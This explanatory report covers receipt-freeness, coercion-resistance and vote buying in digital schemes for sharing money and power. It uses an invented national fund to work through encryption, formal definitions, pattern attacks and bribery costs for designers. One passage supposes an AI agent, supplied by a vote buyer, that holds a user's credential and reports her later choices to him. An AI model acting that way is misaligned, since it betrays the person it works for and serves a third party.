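# Receipt-freeness, coercion and vote buying in digital schemes for sharing wealth and power

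## Secret ballots, digital choices and the example used throughout

A voting system is receipt-free if voters cannot prove to anyone else how they voted, even if they want to. Most people know this property from the polling booth, where voters mark a paper alone, drop it in a box and leave with no proof of their choice. Digital systems lose it easily. Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, pointed out that the checkable electronic voting schemes of their day all let voters carry away evidence of their vote, which made it practical to buy or extort votes.

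A *receipt* here is anything, on paper or not, that lets a person convince someone else how they voted or allocated their share. The problem also arises outside elections, in any digital system where many people each control a small part of something valuable, such as a vote in an online organisation or a share of public money.

### Why ballots became secret

In the British colony of Victoria before 1856, a voter wrote his own name and the candidate's on a piece of paper and handed it to an official, who asked him aloud to confirm his choice while a clerk recorded it in a book. Hirst's *Making Voting Secret* describes the effects of open voting in England, where the practice came from. Before an election, the landowner's agent told tenant farmers how to vote, and he might not renew the lease of a tenant who disobeyed. Shopkeepers who depended on the estate's business also had to be careful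 how they voted. Such pressure was less common in Victoria, but at a public meeting in Melbourne in 1851 one speaker described a landlord who gave a shopkeeper a week's notice for voting against his wishes.

Open voting also suited people who were glad to sell their votes. Some voters who did not care about the outcome waited until late afternoon, when the count was close, and voted for the candidate who offered the most drink. According to the Australian Parliament's *Papers on Parliament No. 37* (2001), the Conservative agent in the English town of Beverley in 1868 kept a list of voters' names and what he had paid each of them.

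William Nicholson, a former mayor of Melbourne, moved for secret voting in December 1855. He argued that candidates would stop paying for food and drink once they could no longer check whether voters had kept their promises. William Stawell, the attorney-general, objected that secrecy would encourage lying, because electors would drink a candidate's grog, promise him their support and then vote against him. Stawell was right that electors could do this, but that ability protects them. People can still make a corrupt bargain under a secret ballot, but the buyer cannot enforce it.

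Secrecy was harder to arrange than its supporters had assumed. If officials simply removed the voter's name from the ballot paper, anybody could slip extra papers into the box undetected. Henry Chapman, a lawyer, solved this with an official ballot paper that the government printed with every candidate's name on it. Officials crossed the voter off the roll and handed over one paper, which the voter marked in a separate compartment and put in a locked box while observers watched. The National Museum of Australia's *Secret ballot introduced* records that Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872 and that almost all US states had the Australian system by 1910. The historical evidence on how much bribery it stopped is mixed. Designers of digital schemes face the same problem of hiding each vote without losing control of the count.

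### A willing seller and an unwilling victim

In both vote buying and coercion, a person chooses as someone else wishes, but a seller agrees to the deal and gains from it, while a victim of coercion obeys to avoid harm. Pieters and Jonker, in *Vote buying revisited*, compare both with ordinary persuasion. Of the three, only coercion can work without the voter's free cooperation, and only persuasion can work without proof that the voter complied.

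American federal law punishes voters who sell their votes, but not voters who are coerced. Under the U.S. Code's *Expenditures to influence voting* (2023), paying for a vote and accepting the payment are both crimes punishable by up to a year in prison, or two if the violation was willful. The U.S. Code's *Intimidation of voters* applies only to whoever intimidates, threatens or coerces a voter.

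The difference matters to designers because a threatened voter wants to deceive the coercer, while a seller may want to help the buyer. The threatened voter will use a hidden way to deceive if she knows about it and dares to try. The seller may install the buyer's software, save data that he ought to delete, or film himself voting. A safeguard that relies on the voter's wish to deceive therefore protects better against coercion than against vote buying. It can still discourage vote buying somewhat, because buyers know that a seller who has a way to cheat may take the money and vote as he likes.

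The proof does not have to be perfect either. Pieters and Jonker describe a buyer who is only 70 per cent sure that any one voter complied. If she buys many votes, about 70 per cent of them will be hers, and that may satisfy her if the price is low enough. They conclude that a lack of receipts stops voters from proving compliance but does not end vote buying.

### Checking the result without proving the choice

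People who take part in a digital scheme need a way to check it, because they cannot watch a ballot box. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2017)5* (2017), a set of standards for electronic voting, requires that voters be able to verify that their vote entered the electronic ballot box unaltered, and that the system supply sound evidence that the results include every authentic vote. It also requires that the system not give voters proof of what they chose for use by third parties. Verifiability and secrecy are each easy to achieve alone. Keeler and Smyth (2026), in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, note that if all voters put their names on their ballots, anyone can check the votes, but no vote is secret.

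Four terms describe what a scheme achieves.

*Individual verifiability* means that a voter can check that their own vote was recorded. Similarly, someone who sends a parcel can use its tracking number to check that the parcel has reached the depot, but a stranger can't use the number to find out what is inside.

*Universal verifiability* means that anyone can check that the result follows from the recorded votes. For example, when officials count ballot papers in public in a village hall, any onlooker can check the total without knowing who marked which paper.

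*Receipt-freeness* means that voters cannot prove how they voted, even if they want to. Suppose a manager offers a bonus to everyone who praised him in the staff suggestion box, where the slips are printed, unsigned and all alike. Any employee can claim the bonus, but none can prove which slip was theirs. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) requires the property to hold even when a voter colludes with the coercer and departs from the official procedure to create evidence. An app that does not show a receipt still fails this test if a modified copy could save one.

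*Coercion-resistance* is a stronger property, which means that a coercer who gives orders, demands abstention or demands keys cannot tell whether the voter obeyed. Some alarm systems offer similar protection with a duress code. If a shop assistant types it in with a robber at her side, the alarm silently calls the police but appears to switch off as normal, so the robber cannot tell that she disobeyed.

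*Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) explains why receipt-freeness alone leaves voters exposed. A coercer can interfere with a vote without learning whom the voter chose. He can order someone not to vote, then check the list of people who did. He can demand a voter's secret key and cast the vote himself. He can also order voters to submit randomly composed ballots. If he does this across a district that leans towards the party he opposes, the random votes roughly cancel out and that party's lead shrinks.

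*An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Ali and Murray, 2016) distinguishes receipt-freeness from coercion-resistance by what the coercer can do. For receipt-freeness, he only watches the election and examines any evidence a cooperating voter gives him. For coercion-resistance, he may also prepare the vote in advance or interact with the voter while she casts it. A coercion-resistant scheme is therefore also receipt-free, and a receipt-free scheme also keeps ballots secret, but the reverse is not true in either case.

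Even the strongest of these properties gives no protection if the coercer can watch the voter for the whole voting period. In that case, Bernhard and colleagues write, "resistance is futile". Officials at a polling station make sure that people vote in private, but nobody does this for people voting by phone at home. Every remote scheme therefore has to assume that its users get some time alone, either when they vote or when they collect their *credential*, the secret key or document that entitles a person to make a choice in the scheme.

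Researchers also use "receipt" for the coded record that lets a voter find their ballot on a public list, which causes some confusion. "Tracking code" is a better name for that record. A tracking code is harmless as long as it does not help the voter prove what the ballot contained.

### Keys, encryption, ledgers and proofs

*Encryption* turns a readable message into one that only the holder of the right key can read. Most voting systems use a kind in which keys come in pairs. Anyone can lock a message with the *public key*, but only the matching *private key* opens it. The authority publishes the public key, each voter's device locks the vote with it, and the authority opens the votes, or only their total, at the end. It can divide the private key among, say, five trustees, so that at least three must cooperate to open anything.

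Key pairs also allow people to sign messages with the private key and anyone to check the signatures with the public key. In many digital schemes, the credential is a private signing key.

Keeler and Smyth work through an encrypted vote with very small numbers. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23.

- The authority chooses 6 as its private key and publishes 5⁶, which leaves 8, as its public key.
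- A voter for candidate 2 picks a random number, 3. She posts 5³, which leaves 10, and 5² × 8³, which leaves 12. Her encrypted vote is the pair (10, 12).
- The authority uses its 6 to cancel the random part, recovers 5² and reads off candidate 2.

A different random number would have given a different pair for the same candidate, so an onlooker cannot sort the ballots by appearance. Real systems use numbers so large that an ordinary computer cannot work out the private key from the public one.

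This example already contains a receipt. If the voter remembers her 3, she can tell it to a buyer, who repeats the calculation with the public key and candidate 2, gets (10, 12) and finds that pair under her name. Encryption hides a vote from people the voter does not want to tell, but it does not stop her from proving her vote to a buyer. Much of the later work on voting systems therefore consists of keeping such numbers from the voter.

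A *public ledger* is a list that everyone can read and add to, but whose entries nobody can erase or alter. Papers on electronic voting call it a bulletin board. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single operator controls it. The ledger lets voters look for their ballots and lets outsiders repeat the count. If it shows readable votes next to the accounts that cast them, it also gives vote buyers a receipt. PSE's *State of Private Voting 2026* (2026) reports that people already trade voting power in open markets on the Ethereum blockchain, because buyers can look up the votes they paid for. PSE is a privacy group at the Ethereum Foundation.

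A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Privacy and Verifiability in Voting Systems* (Jonker, Mauw and Pang, 2013) illustrates it with two billiard balls and a colour-blind friend. The friend holds one ball in each hand, puts both behind his back, switches them or not, and shows them again. Someone who sees that the colours differ can always say whether he switched. Someone bluffing about two identical balls would be right half the time, and would pass ten rounds about once in a thousand attempts. The friend ends up convinced that the colours differ without learning which ball is which. In voting systems, the authority uses a mathematical version of this to prove that it added up the encrypted votes correctly without opening any of them. A voter uses one to prove that an encrypted ballot holds exactly one valid choice rather than,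 say, five votes for the same candidate.

### The example: a $10 billion fund

The calculations in this report use an invented scheme. A country sets up a public fund of $10 billion a year and gives each of its ten million adults a say over it through an app. Each adult directs $1,000 a year to one or more projects on an approved list. Nobody may keep the money or withdraw it as cash. A *directed budget* is a sum like this, which one person may assign to approved recipients but may not keep. Each adult also has one vote in the election of the fund's board, which decides what goes on the list.

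Ana, a participant, directs $600 to a clinic and $400 to a library, then votes for a board candidate. She wants to know that her $600 is in the clinic's total. A journalist who has never met her wants to know that all the totals add up to no more than $10 billion and match what people chose. The clinic's director has promised Ana $100 if she can show that she picked the clinic. Her brother-in-law, who thinks all $1,000 should go to his own project, has asked for her phone. A good scheme lets Ana and the journalist check what they want to know without letting the clinic's director or her brother-in-law confirm how she chose.

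Ana's two choices carry different risks. Her directed budget sends money straight to a recipient, who can pass some of it back to her. Her board vote is one of ten million and delivers nothing by itself, but anyone who gathered enough of these votes would control the list that all the money depends on.

Proposals to share the wealth from artificial intelligence, or control over it, through individual choices carry the same risk as Ana's fund. If participants can prove what they chose, someone can pay or threaten them to choose a certain way.

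Anyone designing or judging such a scheme can start by finding the receipts, including those that nobody meant to create. The next step is to estimate how much money a choice is worth, since a weak receipt matters far more when a choice is worth hundreds of dollars than when it is worth a few cents. They can then weigh the evidence from elections and from organisations that vote by blockchain on what buyers and coercers do, before choosing a voting method. The credential also needs protection, because a person who rents out a whole account doesn't need to prove any single choice. Once the scheme is running, they can check it for bought and forced choices, and use everything they have learned to decide whether to give people money of their own, a budget to direct, a vote, or some mixture of these.

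## Finding everything that could prove a choice

Most receipts start out as something useful. Ana's app keeps the data she needs to check that the fund recorded her choice correctly. If she shows that data to the clinic's director, he can run the same check.

### Repeating the encryption

In the small example of encryption, the random number 3 let a buyer confirm that the pair (10, 12) held a vote for candidate 2. The voter cannot lie to him about the random number, because the first number of the pair depends only on it, and 3 is the only number from 0 to 21 that produces 10. With the 3 fixed, a vote for candidate 1 would have given (10, 7) and a vote for candidate 3 would have given (10, 14), so only a vote for candidate 2 matches the pair.

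An app could delete the random number as soon as it encrypts the vote, but a seller can run a modified copy that keeps it. The buyer can also encrypt the vote himself. Juels and colleagues describe an attacker who hands the voter an encrypted ballot and then looks for it on the ledger.

Tuinstra and Benaloh found the same defect in general methods for computing a public result from a group's private inputs. A fund that adds up ten million private allocations performs this kind of computation, so calling the choices "allocations" instead of "votes" does not remove the problem.

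Their remedy needed a voting booth. A trusted centre prepared an encrypted "yes" and an encrypted "no" for each voter, in random order. It proved to everyone that the pair held one of each, but only the voter, inside the booth, learned which was which. She could then cast either one and lie about her choice. Their second scheme divided the centre's work among several authorities. Researchers had believed that it was receipt-free too, but Hirt and Sako showed in *Efficient Receipt-Free Voting Based on Homomorphic Encryption* that voters could still prove their votes.

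Another remedy is for someone else to add a second random number. Suppose the voter sends (10, 12) to the authority privately, and the authority picks 4. It multiplies the first number by 5⁴ and the second by 8⁴, which gives (17, 1), and posts that instead. The new pair still decrypts to candidate 2. The voter knows her 3 but not the authority's 4, so she can't reproduce (17, 1) for a buyer. With numbers this small he could try every possibility, but he couldn't with the much larger numbers used in practice. The delivery must be private because a buyer who intercepted (10, 12) could still check it against her 3.

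The authority could have swapped the voter's vote while changing its appearance. *Audit-or-Cast* (Rojjha, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) lets her test for this. Before she casts the ballot, she may demand the random numbers added by the talliers, the servers that count the votes. Once she has checked them, the ballot becomes void and she has to start again. She can repeat the test as often as she likes, but she never learns the numbers added to the ballot she finally casts. The method assumes private channels and at least one honest tallier.

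Rojjha and colleagues compare their system with eight earlier ones and find that none of them is receipt-free under their definition. The comparison favours their own design. One of the earlier systems fails if the voter shares her code sheet and a record of the session, and another fails if she photographs the ballot before casting it. In both cases the receipt comes from material that the designers expected to stay private.

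### Two formal tests

Researchers have turned the idea of a receipt into tests that a scheme can pass or fail. Delaune, Kremer and Ryan (2006), in *Coercion-Resistance and Receipt-Freeness in Electronic Voting*, asked whether an observer can distinguish a voter who obeys from one who only pretends to. Delaune and Kremer, in *Formalising security properties in electronic voting protocols*, set out the version for receipt-freeness. Suppose a coercer wants Ana to vote for candidate *c*, but she prefers *a*. Ben, another honest voter, takes whichever of the two she leaves, so that the totals stay the same. In slightly simplified notation, the scheme is receipt-free if Ana has some way of pretending, written Ana′, such that for every *a* and *c*:

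S[Ana(*c*) + everything she learned | Ben(*a*)] ≈ S[Ana′ | Ben(*c*)]

S stands for the rest of the voting system, and ≈ means that no attacker can tell the two sides apart. On the left, Ana votes for *c* and forwards all her secret data to the coercer. On the right, she sends him invented data, and a further condition requires her real vote to go to *a*. The simple encrypted ballot fails this test because Ana can send a random number that reproduces her ledger entry as a vote for *c* only if she really voted for *c*.

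In this test Ana sends data to the coercer but receives no instructions. The test therefore doesn't cover a buyer who supplies the encrypted ballot in advance. In *Classifying Privacy and Verifiability Requirements for Electronic Voting*, Langer, Schmidt and colleagues separate receipt-freeness from coercion-resistance by whether the voter receives instructions.

Langer and colleagues report that some researchers considered receipt-freeness stronger than coercion-resistance because of deniable encryption, which lets people pretend that an encrypted message contained something else. This helps a victim who wants to lie, but a seller can decline to use it. Juels and colleagues reply that it doesn't protect the victim either, since a coercer can dictate the numbers she must use. Rojjha and colleagues write that receipt-freeness implies coercion-resistance, which contradicts the usual view that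 coercion-resistance is the stronger property. Anyone who judges a scheme needs to check which definition its designers used. A fund that worries about willing sellers should ask for a definition in which the voter follows the buyer's instructions from the start.

Juels and colleagues define coercion-resistance through a game with a coin. If the coin lands one way, Ana gives the coercer a fake key and secretly casts her own vote. If it lands the other way, she gives him her real key and does not vote. The coercer can cast ballots with whatever key he received. He then reads the ledger and the result, and guesses how the coin fell. His success is compared with that of a second coercer, who plays an ideal version in which he learns nothing except the final totals:

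advantage = |P(correct guess in the real scheme) − P(correct guess in the ideal version)|

The scheme passes if this advantage is negligible. For example, a coercer who is right 52 per cent of the time in both versions has learned nothing from the scheme itself. One who is right 90 per cent of the time in the real scheme and 52 per cent in the ideal version has an advantage of 0.38.

The definition uses this comparison because totals alone can expose a voter. If the coercer knows that all 100 other voters will take part, he can infer from a total of 101 votes that Ana voted too. No encryption can prevent this, so any protection against coercion requires some uncertainty about what other people will do.

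The definition in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) requires that the voter's plan for escaping coercion succeed with overwhelming probability and, separately, that the coercer have only a limited chance of noticing it. Designers can easily forget the first condition, but Ana gains nothing from fooling her brother-in-law if the fund then counts his choice instead of hers.

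### Orders that a coercer can check without a receipt

The game covers three attacks that remain possible in a receipt-free scheme: forced abstention, forced random voting and the surrender of keys.

Most of the receipt-free schemes that Juels and colleagues examined did not prevent forced abstention, because voters identified themselves when they cast their ballots. The one apparent exception checked the voter roll privately, but outsiders then could not confirm that only registered people had voted. Juels and colleagues conclude that any coercion-resistant scheme needs at least an anonymous channel, a way to submit a ballot without revealing who sent it. In Ana's fund, the danger of forced abstention also depends on what the fund does with unused budgets. If it divides them in proportion to everyone else's choices, her brother-in-law gains whenever a supporter of a rival project stays away.

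Forced random voting can cost a project most of its money. Suppose the app shows Ana 20 encrypted options in a shuffled order that only she knows, and the ledger records which position she picked. Her brother-in-law can't tell which position is the clinic, but he can order her to pick the first one and check that she did. If he does this to 1,000 people who would each have given their whole $1,000 to the clinic, about one in 20 will pick it by chance, so it will receive roughly $50,000 instead of $1 million.

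A coercer who demands the voter's key can usually check it against her public key. She therefore needs a fake key that looks real to him. The voting protocol that Juels and colleagues propose is based on this idea. Locking the key inside a device makes the key harder to hand over, but the voter can still hand over the device.

### What software cannot provide alone

Chevallier-Mames, Fouque and colleagues (2006), in *On Some Incompatible Properties of Voting Schemes*, proved that universal verifiability conflicts with receipt-freeness in a common type of scheme. Suppose a voter's public record *B* depends only on public information *P*, her identity *V*, her vote *v* and a random number *r* that she may choose:

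B = h(P, V, v, r)

Universal verifiability requires each record to correspond to only one vote. Otherwise, the same ledger could support two different results. Anyone who learns *r* can therefore confirm the vote *v*, which makes *r* a receipt. An app that encrypts Ana's choice on her phone and posts it under her account fits this formula exactly.

The proof does not apply if the record also depends on something that the voter did not choose and cannot show to others. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues mention secret channels to the authority, tamper-resistant devices and exchanges between several voters. They consider secret channels unrealistic and extra exchanges inefficient. Secret channels seem more realistic for a public fund, which could meet each participant in person once. A later version of *On Some Incompatible Properties of Voting Schemes* limits the claim to systems that publish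 the list of people who voted and count how often they chose each candidate. The claim would still cover a fund with a public list of participants and public totals.

The secret channel has to be *untappable*, meaning that the coercer cannot record even the encrypted messages on it. According to Langer and colleagues, Hirt concluded that receipt-freeness always needs some physical assumption, and that the weakest sufficient one is an untappable channel from the authorities to the voters. Ordinary encryption is not enough, because if Ana's brother-in-law has recorded an encrypted message to her, she can give him her key and he can open it. Without a recording, he cannot tell whether she made up the message she shows him. A conversation at an enrolment desk can be untappable, and Juels and colleagues suggest that a letter might be, but a phone notification is not. They also assume that the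 voter cannot keep a record of her registration that would convince anyone later.

Loki, a voting protocol from 2024, tried to protect voters from last-minute coercion without giving them a secret credential to store. Each ballot carried a hidden list of the ballots the voter had earlier cast freely, and a trusted server ignored ballots with the wrong list. A coerced voter could give the coercer a false list. Qiao and colleagues showed that the coercer can guess the real list, especially early in an election, and then cast a ballot that the voter's evasion strategy cannot defeat. They supported this with data from Estonian elections. They also proved that no protocol in a large class, which includes all the well-known designs, can stop last-minute coercion unless the voter and the authorities have agreed on a secret beforehand. The fund would have to arrange that secret when people enrol,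 because it cannot safely send one to someone a coercer is already watching.

Encrypted records may also become readable over time. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues proved that a universally verifiable scheme cannot keep votes private from an adversary with unlimited computing power, unless every registered voter votes. Such an adversary could leave out one record, recompute the total and read the missing vote from the difference. No one has unlimited computing power, but Langer and colleagues assume only about ten years of safety for well-chosen encryption and warn that it may fail after 20 years or more. If the fund writes Ana's encrypted choices to a permanent blockchain, a coercer can threaten her today because he may be able to read them later.

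Removing the checks would not solve these problems. Cortier and Lallemand argue in *Voting* that voters cannot have privacy without individual verifiability. For example, if voters cannot tell whether the authority has dropped their ballots, a dishonest authority can discard every ballot except Ana's and read her choice from the total.

### Ballots that identify the voter

A choice can also be its own receipt. Suppose the fund lists 20 projects and lets Ana divide her $1,000 in steps of $10, which amounts to splitting 100 points among 20 projects. One way to count the possible splits is to imagine 100 points in a row with 19 dividers between the projects. There are 119 places, and 19 of them hold dividers, which gives

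C(119, 19) ≈ 5 × 10²¹

different ballots. That is about 500 trillion for each of the ten million participants. The clinic's director can tell Ana to use one particular split, wait for the fund to publish all the ballots without names, and search for it. If it appears, he can be almost certain that it is hers.

He loses little money by doing this. If he demands $900 for the clinic, Ana still has ten points to spread over the other 19 projects. She can do that in 13,123,110 ways, enough to give every adult in the country a different pattern. A few of these patterns would turn up by chance, but he can avoid the obvious ones.

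Researchers call this the Italian attack, after a practice that Bernhard and colleagues say was once prevalent in Sicily. It suits elections in which voters rank many candidates. Benaloh, Moran and colleagues (2008), in *Shuffle-Sum*, note that an Australian Senate election has about 70 candidates and so allows 70! rankings, a number with 101 digits. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) describes an attacker who demands that a voter rank the attacker's candidate first, followed by unpopular candidates in a fixed order. The attacker then looks for that order while observing the count as a scrutineer.

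Australia has had to choose between letting outsiders check the count and keeping votes secret. For voters who wrote their own ranking, the electoral commission used to publish only first preferences. Benaloh and colleagues write that this usually let outsiders verify only three or four of the six seats in each state. After organisations campaigned for more transparency, the commission released the complete data, which let anyone check the count but also let a coercer search for patterns.

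Free text makes it even easier for an attacker to prescribe a pattern. Juels and colleagues exclude write-in candidates from their model because an attacker could tell each voter to write in a different random string. He could then look for the strings in the published results, and none of those votes would help a real candidate. A box where Ana can suggest a new project carries the same risk if the fund publishes the answers.

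Even the number of ballots a person casts can form a pattern. In schemes that let people vote again, a coercer can order someone to vote an unusual number of times. *VoteAgain* (2020) describes how this lets him detect a later secret vote if the server publicly groups each voter's ballots and keeps only the last. Suppose two voters have each cast two ballots. If one secretly votes again, the groups contain three ballots and two, and the coercer sees that the group he expected has changed.

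Coarser choices weaken the attack. If Ana could divide her money only in steps of $250, there would be 8,855 possible ballots, with more than 1,100 participants per ballot on average. Some combinations would still be rare, so the attack would still be possible.

### Publishing only the totals

The fund can remove most pattern receipts by never publishing individual ballots in readable form. The encryption in the small example lets it add hidden numbers without opening them. Suppose each hidden number is now the points someone gives to the library. Ana's entry is (17, 1), which hides 2 points. Ben gives 1 point, uses the random number 2 and posts (2, 21). Anyone can multiply the entries, first number with first and second with second, which leaves (11, 21). The authority opens only this product, recovers 5³ and announces 3 points. It also proves that it opened the product correctly.

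This method suits a directed budget because the result consists of sums. Ranked elections need more work because ballots pass from one candidate to another during the count. Benaloh and colleagues developed a method that keeps ranked ballots encrypted throughout, and tested a version of it on part of the data from a state election in Victoria. They found it computationally demanding but feasible. *STAR-Vote* (2012), a design for polling stations, also gives strong assurance about the tally without publishing the full set of raw ballots.

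*vVote* (2014) does not try to stop Italian attacks, and it dismisses a more difficult attack as not worth defending against because the existing paper system already allows the Italian one. That argument is reasonable for a new machine in an election that already runs on paper. It is weaker for Ana's fund, because its designers are free to choose what they publish and its participants could be matched with their patterns automatically.

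Totals can still reveal how people chose when few of them pick an option. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) describes a coercer who orders a rival's supporters to vote for a candidate he expects to get no other votes. If that candidate's total is zero, he knows they all disobeyed. The paper proposes leaving some ballots unopened so that a voter can say hers is among them. The fund cannot easily do the same because it has to pay out all the money. It could publish one combined total for its smallest projects, but each project would still learn its own total when it was paid.

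Frequent updates can also reveal individual choices in large projects. If the app shows live totals and the clinic's total rises by $600 just after Ana presses the button at three in the morning, its director has proof of her choice. Publishing the totals only once, after everyone has finished, prevents this. Breaking them down by village or age group would bring back the problem of small numbers.

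### An inventory for the example fund

For each trace that Ana's choice leaves, the designer can ask whether she could have produced the same evidence after choosing differently. The fund can test this before it opens by having some testers choose the clinic and others the library, then having all of them try to persuade a judge that they chose the clinic. If the judge is clearly better than chance at telling who really did, the app produces a receipt.

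| Trace | Can Ana fake it? | What the fund can do |
|---|---|---|
| Readable ledger entry under her account | No. The buyer reads it himself. | Encrypt choices and publish totals |
| Encrypted ledger entry | No, if she or her device can reveal all the random numbers in it. Otherwise she can lie about its contents. | Have another party add randomness over a private channel |
| Public list of who took part | No. It shows whether she obeyed an order to abstain. | Hide participation from outsiders |
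| Confirmation message naming her choice | Yes, if it is plain text. No, if it carries a digital signature or the buyer can open her account. | Confirm receipt without naming the choice |
| Screenshot | Yes, with an image editor, unless it contains a code that the buyer can check | Leave out codes that depend on the choice |
| Live screen-sharing | Only with a convincing imitation of the app | Let her change the choice later without leaving a trace |
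| Recipient's donor list | No. The recipient gets it from the fund. | Pay each recipient one lump sum without names |
| AI agent's log | Yes, if she can edit it. No, if the provider vouches for it or the buyer runs the agent. | Keep the choice and its random numbers out of the log |

A confirmation does not have to reveal how the voter voted. Rivest and Smith's *Three Voting Protocols* describes paper voting systems in which the voter takes home a copy that she can look up on a public website without it showing her vote. In one variant, she may take home a copy of another voter's ballot. But Langer and colleagues point out that if a voter can pass on proof that the authorities counted her ballot as she intended, the scheme cannot be receipt-free.

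A screenshot is weak evidence by itself, but one that shows $600 for the clinic and a tracking code is much harder to fake if the buyer can find the code on the ledger with a matching time. Voting by phone also removes a protection that polling stations have. *vVote* counts as receipt-free only if voters do not photograph their candidate lists. Officials at a polling station can enforce that, but nobody can when people vote at home on a phone with a camera.

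Live screen-sharing lets the buyer watch the whole process and ask Ana to scroll or reopen a page. A practice mode that looks exactly like the real app would help her deceive him, but he could demand that she reinstall the app while he watches. The more reliable defence is to let her replace her choice afterwards, as the blockchain voting system MACI does. The buyer then sees a genuine choice but can't tell whether it is her final one. The replacement must leave no visible trace, and Ana needs some time alone to make it.

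Donor lists are especially dangerous because the clinic's director is both the buyer and the person who receives the money. If the fund sends him names, he can pay Ana without asking her for evidence. Even without names, if each allocation arrives as a separate payment, he can tell her to send $610 at noon and then check whether it arrives. A thank-you page that opens only for donors gives him the same information.

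An AI agent that allocates the money for Ana creates records that an ordinary app may not. These may include her instruction, the form the agent filled in and the fund's reply. A buyer has little reason to trust a text file on Ana's computer, because she can rewrite it, but he has much more reason to trust a record that the agent's provider has signed or hosts on its own website. He could also run an agent himself and offer it to Ana for free. He would then need no log from her, because his own software made the choice. If that agent also holds her credential, it can report any later change to him, so being able to replace her choice protects her only if she can do it without the agent.

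## Working out what a choice is worth to a buyer

The harm a receipt can do depends on the least a participant would accept for her choice and the most a buyer could gain from it. In an election with millions of voters, these two sums can be very far apart.

### Why a vote sells for less than the outcome is worth

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gives an example in *Votes as buy orders*. An attacker wants a decision that would bring him 20,000 points and make each of 1,000 voters lose 100. Each voter has a 1 per cent chance of deciding the result, so a vote for the attacker costs her 1 point on average. If he offers 5 points a vote, every voter who thinks only of her own gain accepts, because she keeps the whole bribe but bears only a thousandth of the harm her vote does. The attacker pays 5,000 points and gains 20,000, while the voters lose 100,000 from the decision.

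Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *B-Privacy*, turn this reasoning into a rule. A voter who cares only about money and the result obeys the buyer if

α × b ≥ Δ × U

Here *b* is the bribe, *U* is what she loses if the buyer's side wins, and Δ is the chance that her vote decides the result. α is her chance of being paid if she obeys, minus her chance of being paid if she doesn't. A perfect receipt makes α equal to 1. If the buyer pays 70 per cent of those who obey and, by mistake, 30 per cent of those who don't, α is 0.4 and he must offer two and a half times as much as he would with a perfect receipt. If he can't tell them apart, α is 0 and no bribe works.

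Suppose that 4 million people besides Ana vote in the election for the fund's board, and that she thinks any lead up to 400,000 votes either way is equally likely. The chance of an exact tie, which her vote would break, is then about 1 in 400,000. If a corrupt board would waste the whole fund and she values her share at $1,000, voting for that board costs her a quarter of a cent on average, and costs all ten million participants together $25,000 on average. She would refuse $20 for her vote if she counted everyone's losses, but accept it if she counted only her own. In practice, her price will come almost entirely from other things, such as the trouble involved, fear of the law and dislike of selling a vote.

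Spreading power more widely can therefore raise the risk of systemic bribery. In *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proved that it does so in their model of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on money and rules through a blockchain. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, explains that people with little voting power have little to lose from an attack and little influence over whether it succeeds. A scheme with ten million equal votes is an extreme case because each person has so little voting power.

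### Buying the board election

Suppose that 4 million of the ten million adults vote, and one slate of candidates leads another by 2 points, or 2,040,000 votes to 1,960,000. Each vote that changes sides reduces the 80,000-vote lead by two, so a buyer who switches 40,001 voters reverses the result. At $20 each, he pays about $800,000 for control of a board that oversees $10 billion a year. If the board steered 1 per cent of one year's money to his projects, they would receive $100 million.

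He could instead pay the leading side's supporters to stay at home. Each abstention reduces the lead by only one vote, so he needs 80,001, which would cost $1.6 million at $20 each. Buying abstentions becomes the cheaper method once the price of each falls below about $10. That could easily happen, because some people who would never vote for a corrupt slate might skip an election, and a public list of who voted would prove that they had stayed at home.

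Third, the buyer could recruit from the 6 million adults who don't vote. The buyer would again need 80,001 people, but these people have no preferred candidate to give up. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* suggests that such people may be ideal targets.

The buyer also has to act before he knows the final lead. If he thinks it could reach 4 points, he has to budget $1.6 million to switch 80,001 votes. If he buys 30,000 votes when he needed 40,001, he spends $600,000 and still loses.

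Even with a secret ballot, the buyer can promise to pay everyone if his side wins. *MACI and group bribe attacks* describes a contract that reads the published result and then pays every registered voter, without proof of how anyone voted. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) calls payments that depend on an attack's success "effective" bribes and payments for following instructions "guided" bribes. An effective bribe is far more expensive here. Ana's vote affects whether she is paid only if it decides the election, so α equals Δ, the two cancel out, and the buyer must offer her the full $1,000 she would lose. Offering that to all ten million people would cost $10 billion, the whole fund. Any other reluctance raises the price further. To overcome even one cent's worth, he would have to add $4,000 to the offer, because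 her vote has only a 1 in 400,000 chance of earning it.

This protection works only if the published totals don't reveal how individuals voted. Equal voting weights help, because an unusual weight can identify a voter. If Alice has 1.2 votes and everyone else has exactly one, the side whose total ends in .2 is hers. Breckenridge and colleagues tested this weakness on 3,844 past votes in 31 DAOs, assuming that ballots were secret and only exact totals were public. They could identify at least one person's choice in 81 per cent of the votes, and everyone's choice in 29 per cent. Adding random noise to the totals, while still announcing the true winner, made bribery about four times as expensive when a buyer needed at least five voters to change the result. Most of the other cases were dominated by a few voters with very large voting weights, and noise helped little there.

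### Paying only for decisive votes

Members of a small committee have a real chance of deciding the result, so they should cost more to bribe. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that a buyer can avoid this extra cost by rewarding decisive votes differently from other votes.

Suppose the fund's board has five members, and a developer wants them to approve a worthless project. Approval takes three votes and would cost each member $10,000. The developer promises every member $1 for a "yes" vote that makes no difference and $10,001 for a "yes" vote that proves decisive. Each member faces these results:

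| Other members voting yes | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (project fails either way) | $0 | +$1 |
| 2 (her vote decides) | $0 | −$10,000 + $10,001 = +$1 |
| 3 or 4 (project passes either way) | −$10,000 | −$9,999 |

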